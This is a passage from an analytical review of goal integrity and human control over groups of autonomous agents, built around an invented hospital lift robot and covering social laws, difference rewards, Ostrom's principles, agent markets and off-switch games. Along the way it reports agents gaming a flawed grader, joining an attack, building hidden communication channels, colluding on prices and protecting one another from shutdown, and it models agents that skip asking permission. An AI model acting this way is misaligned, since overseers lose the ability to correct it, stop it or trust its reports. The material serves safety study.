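The robot's mission matches the purpose if both correspond to the same set of world states. This alignment is triangular because it links purpose and mission through the states of the world, rather than by comparing what people see with what the robot senses. A further function links each point of the mission to a point of the purpose and gives it that point's utility. Without this function, people and the robot could agree on which states matter but disagree on whether they are good or bad. Baldassarre and colleagues accept that a partial match may be good enough, and suggest measuring the overlap with more weight on the states that matter most.

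### A new building with one lift

Suppose the hypothetical robots learned their mission in a building with four lifts. A robot there could hold one lift at its floor without defeating the purpose, because patients could use the other three. The hospital then moves the robots to a new building with one lift. The mission stays the same, but holding the lift now leaves calls unanswered. The robots must therefore replace the old goal with a new one, such as riding only when nobody has called and leaving the lift empty afterwards. A robot that had stored "hold a lift" with no link to a purpose would have no reason to stop.

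But the mission refers to lift calls, while the purpose refers to patients. Suppose a robot has been in the new building's lift for two minutes and its delivery is on time:

| Who is waiting | Serves the purpose? | What the robot detects | Serves the mission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | No call | Yes |
| A patient who pressed the button two minutes ago | No | A call | No |
| A patient who has waited two minutes but can't reach the button | No | No call | Yes |

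The robot gets the same reading in the first and third cases, so any mission based on that reading has to treat them alike. The definitions imply that an exact match is possible only if the robot's readings differ wherever the purpose does. The hospital could solve this problem by putting a camera beside the lift, but not by wording the purpose better.

The framework also changes how to judge what a robot has learned. Sometimes a user is satisfied if the robot can reach one state that serves the purpose. In other cases the user will pick specific tasks later and wants the robot to master as many of the relevant ones as possible. For a finite list of goals, the score in the second case is

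(sum of R(g) over all g in G) / (number of goals in G)

where G contains the goals that serve the purpose and R(g) is the robot's competence at g, from 0 to 1. Baldassarre and colleagues' original objective averaged over every goal the environment allowed. In the invented ward with 1,000 possible goals, a robot that masters only the ten that staff ask for scored 0.01 by that standard and now scores 1. One that masters 500 of the others falls from 0.5 to 0. However, goals outside G count as zero, not as a loss. Opening a patient's bag would waste the robot's time but not lower its score, so people would have to state separately that it must not do so.

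### Four difficulties

The most basic difficulty is getting the robot's mission to match the human purpose. The designer can build the purpose into the robot, or the user can show the robot examples from which it infers the mission. The user and the robot can also share a description in ordinary language, though they may interpret it differently.

Examples can convey an aim that nobody wrote down. If staff always give way to patients at the lifts, a robot that watches them might learn to do the same, but it has to see deliveries during which a patient wants the lift. If this happens in 5% of deliveries, the chance that 20 randomly chosen deliveries include no such case is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the robot would then have no evidence that patients come first. With 100 deliveries, the chance falls below 1%.

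The robot must also ground its mission, which means working out what would fulfil that mission in a particular place. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a robot told to sort fruit could use computer vision to find two apples, two pears and two containers, then imagine an arrangement that fits the mission. Patients are harder to recognise, because a patient may be sitting quietly in a corridor in ordinary clothes.

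Desires can also conflict. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, had already treated the balancing of a robot's drives as part of designing its purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues describe two methods. In a strict hierarchy, the robot satisfies its higher desires up to some threshold before it attends to lower ones. This suits safety, but if patient access has to be perfect first, a robot in a busy building might never enter the lift. In the more flexible method, priorities change with circumstances and the robot chooses by a softmax rule, under which the probability of following desire i is

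e^(vᵢ) / (e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + …)

Here vᵢ is the current priority of desire i. If a hypothetical robot gives its mission a priority of 2 and its curiosity a priority of 1, it follows curiosity 27% of the time. In a fleet of 100 such robots, about 27 would be exploring at any moment, and some might be practising with the lift doors. The framework therefore permits goals that serve a built-in need but not the stated purpose, and how often robots act on them depends on the priorities.

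The fourth difficulty is sharing a purpose among several robots. Baldassarre and colleagues see no particular problem if the robots work independently, since each can learn the mission by itself. If they have to collaborate, each might take on a mission covering part of the purpose. The robots in the invented example deliver independently but still compete for the lift. Suppose the purpose allows the whole fleet 20 minutes of lift time an hour. Divided equally, each of the 100 robots would get 12 seconds, which is too short for a ride. The robots would have to take turns, and the purpose doesn't determine whose turn it is.

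### A test with coloured cubes

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with hypothetical scenarios. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested one part of it in simulation. A robot arm stood on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. A user told it to learn to manipulate blue objects, or green ones. A vision program listed the objects on the table, and a language model chose those relevant to the purpose.

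The arm then began its exploration near a relevant object. Its reward had three equal parts: one for novelty, one for coming within 15 cm of the object and one for lifting it at least 5 cm. Cartoni and colleagues tested it afterwards on 24 goals:

| Type of goal | Number |
|---|---|
| Take up a posture | 6 |
| Reach a cube | 2 |
| Push a cube | 8 |
| Pick up a cube and place it in a box | 8 |

They compared it with LEXA, an earlier system that explores without a purpose, and with their own version of LEXA's successor, ALAN. The robot with a purpose did better on goals involving the cube it had been told about, and somewhat worse on unrelated ones. It learned to pick up and place cubes, which the other systems did not begin to learn.

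Cartoni and colleagues plot the success rates but don't list them, and they trained each condition only three times, except LEXA, which they trained nine times. Part of the gain probably came from the reward for lifting, which LEXA didn't have. Still, the weaker results on the unrelated cube suggest that the stated purpose focused what the robot learned.

The experiment shows that a purpose can save learning time, but it provides little evidence about safety because nothing on the table could be harmed. In the invented hospital, the same method might even make matters worse. A language model asked which objects matter for delivering supplies would probably list the lifts, so the robot would start exploring beside them and earn rewards for interacting with them.

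Tests on physical robots are also under way. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes planned demonstrators for PILLAR-Robots, a project that helped to fund Cartoni and colleagues' work. ISTC's *intrinsic motivation* page lists the project's end date as 30 September 2026. PAL Robotics, one of the partners, reports in *PILLAR-Robots* that its TIAGo robots are part of the experiments but gives no results.

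### Screening goals before agents adopt them

In the cube experiment, the language model chose what the robot would learn about before the robot formed any goals. A system could also screen goals after an agent proposes them, by rejecting those that conflict with the stated purpose or by ranking them all. Automated screening would be much faster than having the invented hospital's staff approve every decision.

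Two experiments give a rough idea of how well such a screen might work, though neither tested one. The AI auditor in Das and colleagues' study slightly more than halved the share of runs in which a second agent acted on a harmful goal. If a screen cut adoption in the invented fleet by the same proportion, each robot that held a lift would recruit just under one other on average instead of two, which is slightly too few for the habit to sustain itself. Shen and colleagues' AI judges ranked single agents and organisations in the same order as human raters did, but were more lenient towards both.

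The harmful goals in Das and colleagues' study, such as leaking confidential data, were easy to recognise as wrong. Holding a lift is harder to recognise as wrong because it looks like a way to deliver faster. It would pass a screen based only on the hospital's written instructions, and might rank highly.

Another weakness of ranking is that an agent that proposes many goals and takes the top one will tend to pick one that the judge has overrated. If 100 goals are equally good and the judge's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the winning goal's score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Picking an overrated goal matters little when all the goals are good, but much more when a few are harmful.

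### Several goals that hold one another back

*Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (Muraven, 2017) instead proposes making badly chosen goals less dangerous by giving an agent several independent top-level goals that compete to control its behavior. Muraven bases this design on the observation that people rarely pursue one aim to the exclusion of everything else. They want to be competent, to be safe and to have friends, and these wants conflict.

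Each goal has a feedback loop that compares the current state with the desired one and acts to reduce the difference. The agent pursues one goal at a time and suppresses the rest. It chooses the goal based on how valuable success would be, how likely it is, and how soon it would come. Muraven adds fatigue to this process. The longer the agent suppresses its other goals, the weaker the suppression becomes, until the agent switches goals even if the current one is going well.

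For example, suppose that delivery has a constant pull of 10 on a robot. Patient comfort starts with a pull of 4, which grows by 1 for every minute the robot ignores it. The two are equal after six minutes, and soon afterwards the robot gives up the lift.

Fatigue does address one cause of harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply to agents that pursue an incomplete objective as far as possible, and a robot that tires of every goal doesn't do that. Muraven also argues that with many goals, a mistake in any one of them does less damage. That seems right if a goal is badly described, but it doesn't help if a goal is missing. A robot with no goal concerning patients might still leave the lift because of fatigue, but only when some other goal happened to take over.

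The timing is also a problem, because the six minutes depend on how quickly the robot tires, and a patient on a stretcher may not have that long. In a group, if another robot took the lift as soon as the first one left, the lift would always be full even though every robot was well balanced.

Muraven developed the proposal two months later in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017). He ran no experiments, but he acknowledges some of the proposal's drawbacks. An agent designed this way is easily distracted, may give up and is less efficient. Training one goal too strongly can backfire; for example, an agent that must never hurt a human can't give an injection. Each agent might also need its own tests, because its goals develop through its own experience.

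He also expects that trying to change or remove a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail. This makes the agent resistant to tampering, but also to correction by the people responsible for it.

Muraven's least convincing claim is that the agent would be "innately aligned with human goals" because it starts from human motives. The list of motives he reproduces includes dominance, gaining control and increasing one's resources. These are close to the drives Omohundro warned about, and a robot with them would have more reason to hold a lift. Muraven would allow some ethical rules to override all other goals, but somebody would have to choose and state them.

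### Whether the gap has only moved

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate their framework with a new robot that has built-in needs for energy and for human company, which a smile satisfies. Its user gives it the purpose of visiting people during the day. The robot also visits them at night, while they sleep, because the user forgot to include anything that counts against it. The user then adds two purposes: not visiting at night, with a utility of −10 for doing so, and recharging at night, worth up to 1. A robot that visits and recharges in the same night now gets −9.

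The rule about night visits was an implicit goal, which the user discovered by watching the robot break it. The stated purpose left this rule out, just as an ordinary instruction would have.

Whether the framework solves the problem of implicit goals depends on what "purpose" covers. If it covers everything people would insist on, a robot whose desires all match it has goal integrity by definition. But nobody can write such a purpose down, so the difficulty is getting the robot to learn it. If "purpose" covers only what people have stated, the robot's desires can match it perfectly even while patients are kept waiting for the lift. In the invented hospital, a purpose space that measures only delivery time would treat two deliveries that took the same time as equal, even if one had kept a patient waiting for an hour.

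On either reading, the framework moves the gap from the goals to the purpose, which can still be an improvement. If the hypothetical robots derive 40 goals in each of five buildings, adding patients to the purpose can correct all 200 goals, provided the robots derive them again. However, an omission also becomes more damaging, because leaving patients out of the purpose affects all 200 goals.

People could try to avoid omissions by stating the purpose more broadly, for instance as the welfare of patients. This would cover lifts, fire doors and many other things that nobody had listed, but it would also leave the robot more to interpret. The robot might conclude that patients benefit most from fast deliveries and hold the lift for that reason. A narrow purpose is easier to check but leaves more out, and probably no wording avoids both problems.

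The approach therefore works best if people keep watching the robots and revising the purpose, as the user in the story did. Revising the purpose after a mistake is acceptable when the mistake is an unwanted visit at night, but not when the first mistake could kill someone. Watching and revising may also be harder with agents whose behaviour keeps changing. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) lists loss of predictability and difficulty in keeping effective control among the particular risks of such agents, and argues for addressing safety before deployment.

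It also matters who states the purpose. *Position: Machine Learning Research Should Be Guided by Explicit, Pluralistic Models of Human Purpose* calls for open processes in which people help set and update purposes, so that developers don't choose values without answering to anyone. It acknowledges the worry that one ideology could capture such a process. Participation would also help catch omissions, because different people notice different things. In the invented hospital, the porters who push stretchers would probably have mentioned the lifts.

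## Rules, incentives and institutions for groups of agents

Even if every robot in the invented fleet served the same well-stated purpose, the robots would still have to settle who uses the lift next. People can influence how they settle it without choosing each robot's goals, by banning certain actions, rewarding robots for their effect on the group, or setting up institutions that make rules and punish breaches. How well these methods work depends on whether someone notices and responds when a robot breaks a rule.

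### Banning some actions in advance

Around 1990, a Stanford project called Gofer aimed to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, each programmed by a different member of the department. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses this project to argue that no single programmer can plan for every encounter between robots. But if the robots resolve each encounter as it happens, they may end up negotiating at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a compromise called a social law, a set of restrictions that every programmer obeys and expects the others to obey. For example, if all robots keep to the right, they don't meet head-on and don't need to negotiate.

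In their model, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), where a is an action and φ describes the states in which the law forbids a. The designers also list focal states, which are the states an agent may need to start from or reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that will take it from the first to the second whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

Suppose the focal states in the invented hospital are the storeroom and three wards on different floors. Without a law, no robot can be sure of reaching a ward on another floor, because another robot might hold the lift all day. A law that bans robots from the lift would confine each robot to one floor. A useful law might require robots to enter the lift in order of arrival and leave as soon as the doors open at their floor.

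This law would forbid a robot from holding the lift, whether it wanted to deliver faster, practise with the doors or do another robot a favour. This helps when agents set their own goals, because the staff don't have to know a robot's goal or bias. However, the guarantee covers only the focal states that the designers listed, so the law might make a harmless new goal, such as collecting laundry from a fourth ward, impossible to reach.

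Shoham and Tennenholtz use robots on an n-by-n grid to show how much the choice of law matters. If the robots can't sense one another, a law can keep them all moving along one fixed path that snakes through every square. They never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot might need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square behind it. If the robots can sense their immediate neighbours, a better law sets up one-way main roads with priority rules at the junctions. A trip that would take t moves on an empty grid then takes at most about t + 2n, so a 100-move trip on the 100-by-100 grid takes at most about 300. This result holds only if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid.

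Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a search for a law. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". In the translation, the agent has to get past one state for each clause, and it can use the action "x" to do so only if the law bans the action "not x". Any law that lets the agent through every state therefore solves the puzzle.

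Trying every law is feasible only for small problems. If a designer has 30 yes-or-no decisions about what to ban, a computer that checks a million laws a second takes 18 minutes to try them all, but with 60 decisions it takes about 36,500 years.

Finding good laws is still easier than computing the best joint plan in advance, which is NEXP-complete, and designers have to find the laws only once. The problem also becomes tractable in some cases, such as when each state allows few transitions, there are few focal states, and agents can travel between them by short, predictable routes. People also find good laws without any search, such as keeping to the right.

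The larger weakness is that Shoham and Tennenholtz assume every agent obeys. They leave open what happens if some don't, and nothing in their model detects or punishes a breach. One disobedient robot standing in the lift would void the guarantee for all the others. A law is much safer when equipment can enforce it. The invented lift, for instance, could open its doors only to the robot whose turn it was.

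### Rewarding each robot for the difference it makes

The staff could instead leave every action open and change the rewards. Suppose n robots in the invented hospital use the same lift and get in one another's way, so that each makes 10 − n deliveries an hour. Together they make

G = n(10 − n)

If each robot is rewarded for its own deliveries, a robot that stays out of the lift earns nothing, so another robot will join as long as it can make at least one delivery. Nine robots crowd into the lift and make nine deliveries in total, no more than a single robot would make alone.

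Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, propose rewarding each agent for the difference it makes to the group. If G₋ᵢ is what the total would be without agent i, the reward is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

They call it the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. For the lift,

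D = n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

| Robots using the lift | Deliveries by each | Total deliveries (G) | Difference made by the last robot to join (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

A sixth robot would make four deliveries, but each of the other five would make one fewer. Its reward would be 4 − 5 = −1, so it does not join. The fleet stops at five robots and makes 25 deliveries, the highest total possible.

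The method works beyond this example because agent i cannot change G₋ᵢ, so any action that raises its reward raises G by the same amount. The staff could get the same result with a toll. The nth robot to join reduces the deliveries of each of the other n − 1 robots by one, so a toll of n − 1 again gives it a reward of (10 − n) − (n − 1) = 11 − 2n. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, treat tolls as a special case of giving agents new goals.

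Adding capacity is not always a good substitute for changing the rewards. In an example that Wolpert and Tumer describe, six drivers split evenly between two roads, and each has a travel cost of 83. After a short cut opens between the roads and every driver settles on the route that is best for them, each driver's travel cost rises to 92. A new service corridor could slow the invented fleet in the same way.

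The staff could also reward every robot with G, which would give each one the right aim. But a robot would then struggle to learn which of its actions helped, because the other 99 robots also affect its reward. The difference reward removes most of this noise. Wolpert and colleagues tested both rewards on 168 simulated agents, who each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar that was best with six guests. When all nights mattered equally, agents rewarded with G took 6,500 weeks to reach the best result, more than 30 times as long as those with difference rewards. When agents received only an equal share of their own night's value, overcrowding got worse over time.

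In the best result from that experiment, six agents went on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all went on the seventh. This maximised G, which did not include fairness to individual agents.

The invented G leaves out patients in the same way. Suppose the staff would agree, if asked, that each robot using the lift harms patients by as much as four deliveries are worth. The true total is then n(10 − n) − 4n, or n(6 − n), which is −27 with nine robots, 5 with five and 9 with three. Difference rewards based on deliveries alone help patients somewhat here because they happen to reduce crowding, but the fleet still stops at five robots instead of three. If holding a lift raised the number of deliveries, the same method would reward robots for holding it. Difference rewards help a group pursue G, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern the harm that follows when a stated objective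 like G is incomplete. Somebody would have to add the harm to patients to the formula to recover the missing goal.

Difference rewards don't require anyone to punish breaches, but they do require someone to measure what the robots do. This was easy in the bar experiment, because each agent's reward depended only on attendance on the night it had chosen. The robots must also care about the reward, because a robot that has come to value holding a lift for its own sake may accept a reward of −1 and stay where it is.

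### Rules that agents are able to break

A norm specifies what agents should do but does not prevent them from doing otherwise. Systems that use norms to govern agents, often called normative systems, need a way to decide what counts as a breach. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) builds a formal framework for this from rules of the form "A counts as B in context C", an idea from the philosopher John Searle. For example, a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union. In the invented hospital, standing in a lift door for more than 30 seconds might count as blocking the lift.

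King's framework has several levels, so that abstract rules can govern concrete ones, as human rights charters govern national laws. Software checks whether a concrete rule could breach an abstract one and searches for the smallest change that would fix it. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has an abstract rule that patients come first. If a manager gave robots priority during the morning rush, the software could flag the conflict before any patient had to wait, but only if someone had written down the abstract rule.

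The framework also covers rules about who may change the rules. Under such rules, the contest that the three Anthropic agents held to choose a programming language would not have counted as a decision, because no user had authorized the agents to make one. King's work can establish that a rule has been broken, but people or machines must still report the facts and act on the verdict.

### Ostrom's principles and the DeepMind swarm

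The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources successfully, and drew eight principles from them in *Governing the Commons*. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (2019) notes that people have since applied them to settings as different as lobster fisheries and the online forums of Usenet. The principles, as *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) and *An institutional approach to computational social creativity* (2016) restate them, could apply to the invented lifts like this:

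| Principle | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only registered robots may use the lifts |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Robots make fewer trips during visiting hours |
| Collective choice by those affected | Porters and patients help to set the rules |
| Monitoring | The lift records who rides and for how long |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then a later turn, then no access |
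| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A clerk rules on complaints within minutes |
| A recognised right to organise | Managers accept rules that the wards make |
| Nested layers | Ward rules fit within hospital rules |

A graduated sanction depends on the seriousness and context of the breach. Other users, or officials who answer to the users, may impose it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets Ostrom's principles as ways of bringing individual and group interests closer together. The difference reward also does this, using a formula.

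Google DeepMind's researchers apply Ostrom's ideas to the 100 agents that faced a flawed grader. According to The Next Web, they argue that repairing graders becomes a race in which cheats are faster and more persistent. The Indian Express reports that they recommend graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules so that swarms can partly govern themselves. Their general point seems right, though repairing this grader would have been the easiest first step.

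A simple model shows why a threat wears off when nobody carries it out, as DeepMind's threat to its agents did. An agent gains by breaking a rule when

g > q × s

where g is the gain, q is the agent's estimate of the chance of punishment, and s is the cost of that punishment. Suppose holding a lift saves an invented robot 3 minutes and the punishment costs it 30. The robot obeys as long as it thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%. If it starts with no idea of that chance and then sees k breaches go unpunished, a standard estimate is

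q = 1/(k + 2)

After nine unpunished breaches, q is 1/11 and the robot starts to hold lifts. Doubling the punishment only delays this until the robot has seen 19 unpunished breaches. A penalty of 4 minutes would be enough to deter it if the staff imposed it every time. Reliable enforcement therefore matters more than severe punishment. Sanctions that start small are easier to impose reliably, because a mistaken one does little harm.

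The DeepMind agents were much better at detecting breaches than at punishing them. The whistleblowers raised the alarm, organised a boycott, asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and suggested repairs to the grader, but they had no sanctions of their own. One agent guessed that the problems were there to test its behaviour, so some of the whistleblowing may have come from a suspicion that people were watching. The experiment did not include sanctions, so it does not show whether they would have worked.

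Collective choice is riskier, because letting agents make the rules protects goal integrity only if most of them already want what their designers want. *Governance by Design* (2026) objects that Ostrom's principles assume a community with stable, shared values, whereas a society of agents has to produce those values and keep checking them. Among the DeepMind agents that knew about the exploit, whistleblowers outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14 and would have won a vote. Among the OpenAI agents active on the message board in July, over 90% joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a vote would probably have approved it. Ostrom's collective-choice principle partly addresses this risk by giving a say to everyone the rules affect, which in a hospital includes the patients.

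### Markets for agents

Another way to share a lift is to sell access to it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine agents that pay one another for favours, perhaps in their own currency. One robot might pay another to do a nearby job, or an assistant might be paid for giving up a hotel booking and spend the payment on something its user values more. In the hospital example, a robot carrying blood could outbid one carrying towels for the next ride.

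They call such a market a sandbox economy and classify it by whether people designed it or it emerged on its own, and by how easily events in it can affect the human economy. They expect that without intervention a large agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A patient in the invented hospital would be worse off than someone with a less capable assistant, because the patient has no assistant and nothing to bid.

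*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for such markets. It starts from the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, not in a single system. It therefore adds three layers of protection to the usual safety work on individual agents: the design of the market, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Several of its measures deal directly with enforcement:

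| Measure | Who or what detects a problem | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on side effects | An automatic calculation of the cost to others | The agent pays more |
| Bond deposited before risky work | An independent AI overseer | The agent loses the bond |
| Reputation system | Records of past behaviour | Other agents stop dealing with it |
| Circuit breaker | Automatic monitoring of the whole market | Activity slows or stops while someone investigates |

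Tomašev and colleagues propose taxing agents for the burden they place on others. In their example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant pays a high fee, because it makes searching harder for everyone else. They also want every agent to have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and a log that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace harm through a long chain of agents.

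At least in theory, these measures address the questions about detection and punishment better than social laws or DeepMind's swarm did. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures still need development, and they acknowledge several weaknesses. Agents may learn to stay just below the threshold that triggers an investigation. People who have to approve important actions may get more requests than they can check. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Careful agents may lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Someone might also take over the enforcement system, which could itself be a group of agents.

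The DeepMind case suggests that a circuit breaker's threshold is hard to set. The agents' average rate of "solving" problems only about doubled once the cheating began, so a breaker set at three times the normal rate would not have tripped.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds for investigation secret, as auditors do, so that agents can't game them. But agents that never see a rule enforced may conclude that it never will be. Overseers can address both problems by hiding what triggers an investigation and publishing the sanctions that follow.

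Bonds and reputations also deter only agents that have something to lose. In July the coordinating agent looked for recruits that had little budget left and so would have had little reason to protect a reputation. Taking away access works even on an agent that doesn't care about penalties. In the invented hospital, a robot that ignores fines still can't hold a lift if the doors won't open for it.

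### Open channels or closed ones

All these institutions need agents to communicate, but bad goals spread through the same channels as complaints. DeepMind's researchers favour openness. They argue that agents that lose their legitimate channels will build hidden ones, so people should provide channels that are attractive, structured and easy to audit. The Next Web adds that cutting communication in their experiment would have stopped the agents from exposing the fraud without preventing the original cheating.

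OpenAI's agents built hidden channels on a public wiki and in a software store, which supports the first part of the argument. But DeepMind's experiment can't show which policy is safer, because it had no comparison group without channels. Restricting contact also worked to some extent in other cases. Most agents in the July test never used the message board, and the ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues planted usually died out when the first agent had only one contact. However, Anthropic's pricing agents matched prices even without a private channel.

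The threshold for spreading gives a way to compare the policies. In the earlier invented example, each lift-holding robot tells 20 others and wins over two of them on average. The staff could limit each robot to eight contacts, which lowers the average won over to 0.8, so the habit dies out without monitoring. Or they could leave the channel open and correct a share r of adopters before they tell anyone. Each adopter then produces 2(1 − r) new adopters on average, which is below 1 only if r is more than half.

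In DeepMind's run, r was zero, so an open channel would have been safer only with fast enforcement. An open channel seems better where people can enforce rules quickly, because it preserves cooperation and lets honest agents raise the alarm. Otherwise, limiting agents' contacts protects more dependably, though agents may find ways around the limits.

Anderson also expects that balancing cooperation against its dangers will be difficult. As a compromise, Tomašev and colleagues would divide a market into compartments and send any request between them through a slow, monitored gateway. The invented hospital could do the same by letting robots talk freely on their own floor and passing messages between floors through a channel that staff can read and close.

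## Keeping people able to correct and stop a group

A robot can ignore rules that no equipment enforces, so the staff of the hypothetical hospital also need robots that stop when told to. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found in *The Off-Switch Game* that this reason can disappear if the agent is trying to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is.

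### The off-switch game

The game has one robot and one human, and the robot moves first. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is whatever the action is worth to the human, or 0 if the robot ends up off.

Suppose a robot in the invented hospital wants to take the lift. The trip is worth +4 if its load is urgent and −6 if a patient needs the lift, and the robot considers these two cases equally likely.

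| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always judges correctly | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 |

Waiting is best because the human allows the good trip and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This is encouraging for implicit goals, because a robot that was never told patients come first still has a reason to ask if it suspects an unwritten rule.

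Real people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

½ × 4(1 − e) − ½ × 6e = 2 − 5e

This falls to zero at an error rate of 40%, and above that the robot does better to switch itself off. If the payoffs were +6 and −4 instead, acting at once would be worth 1 and waiting would be worth 3 − 5e. These are again equal at 40%, but above that the robot goes ahead without permission.

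Confidence has a similar effect. A robot that is certain the trip is worth +4 gets 4 by acting and 4(1 − e) by waiting, so even a small chance of human error is a reason not to ask. Sometimes it is right not to ask, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that whether an agent defers depends on how much it trusts its own judgement and the human's. But a robot can be confident and wrong, for instance because its designers left patients out of its goal, and it would then ignore the switch when the staff most needed it.

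The result also depends on the rest of the set-up. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that small changes, such as repeating the game or making human feedback burdensome, can make such an agent resist correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For agents with goal autonomy, the most serious limitation is that the result assumes the robot is already trying to serve the human. If a robot has come to value holding a lift for its own sake, the staff's answer gives it no information it cares about.

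### Agents that would each wait if they were alone

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to several agents with one human overseer. The agents choose simultaneously whether to act, wait or switch off. They share the same true payoff but may hold different beliefs about it. An agent is individually corrigible if it finds waiting at least as good as its other options when all the other agents are off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.

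Agents that pass the individual test can fail as a group. The simplest example comes from a draft of the paper, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. In each cell, the first number is system 1's payoff and the second is system 2's:

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
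| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is individually corrigible. If system 2 acts, system 1 gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both waiting, which would give each system twice as much. If neither system would switch itself off, each should wait only if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a case of their model, because the two countries have separate payoffs and separate overseers.

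The published example does fit the model. Two agents run advertising campaigns for one firm, and a manager can stop either campaign. If both run, the firm splits its budget 40/60, so the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would earn alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake.

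If campaign 2 is cancelled, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it launches, because waiting would risk the manager running only campaign 2, which agent 1 thinks will lose money. In the only equilibrium where neither agent chooses at random, both launch without asking.

A margin of 0.01 means that these agents were barely corrigible. But Agrawal and colleagues say they have found the same effect with many other ways of combining payoffs. They prove that corrigibility carries over to the group if payoffs add up, so that an agent's action is worth the same whatever the others do. If payoffs depart even slightly from this, corrigibility can fail to carry over. With the same uncertainty and manager, an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An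 agent that expects 0.4 waits, but if another agent's action adds 0.15 to that value, it expects 0.55 and acts.

Payoffs are nearly additive for hypothetical robots that work on separate floors, but not for robots that share a lift. Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that agents' actions are nearly independent, or using rewards that account for agents' effects on one another, such as difference rewards. The agents they study cannot communicate or revise their beliefs, and either ability could help or hurt. In an earlier, simpler analysis, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop found that designers can make agents corrigible in particular cases by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and the human.

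These theoretical results assume agents that care only about the payoff, but real agents may have other reasons to resist. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported in 2026 that language models sometimes act to protect one another from shutdown. Anderson adds that training agents to withstand exploitation by other agents may tie them more closely to their current goals and so make them less corrigible.

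### Ranking obedience above the task

A designer could avoid relying on an agent's doubts by making obedience a goal in itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, first proves that no single reward can secure every aspect of corrigibility in all the environments he considers, which include ones where the agent can tamper with its reward. He then replaces the single reward with five objectives in strict order of priority. The weights in this table are invented:

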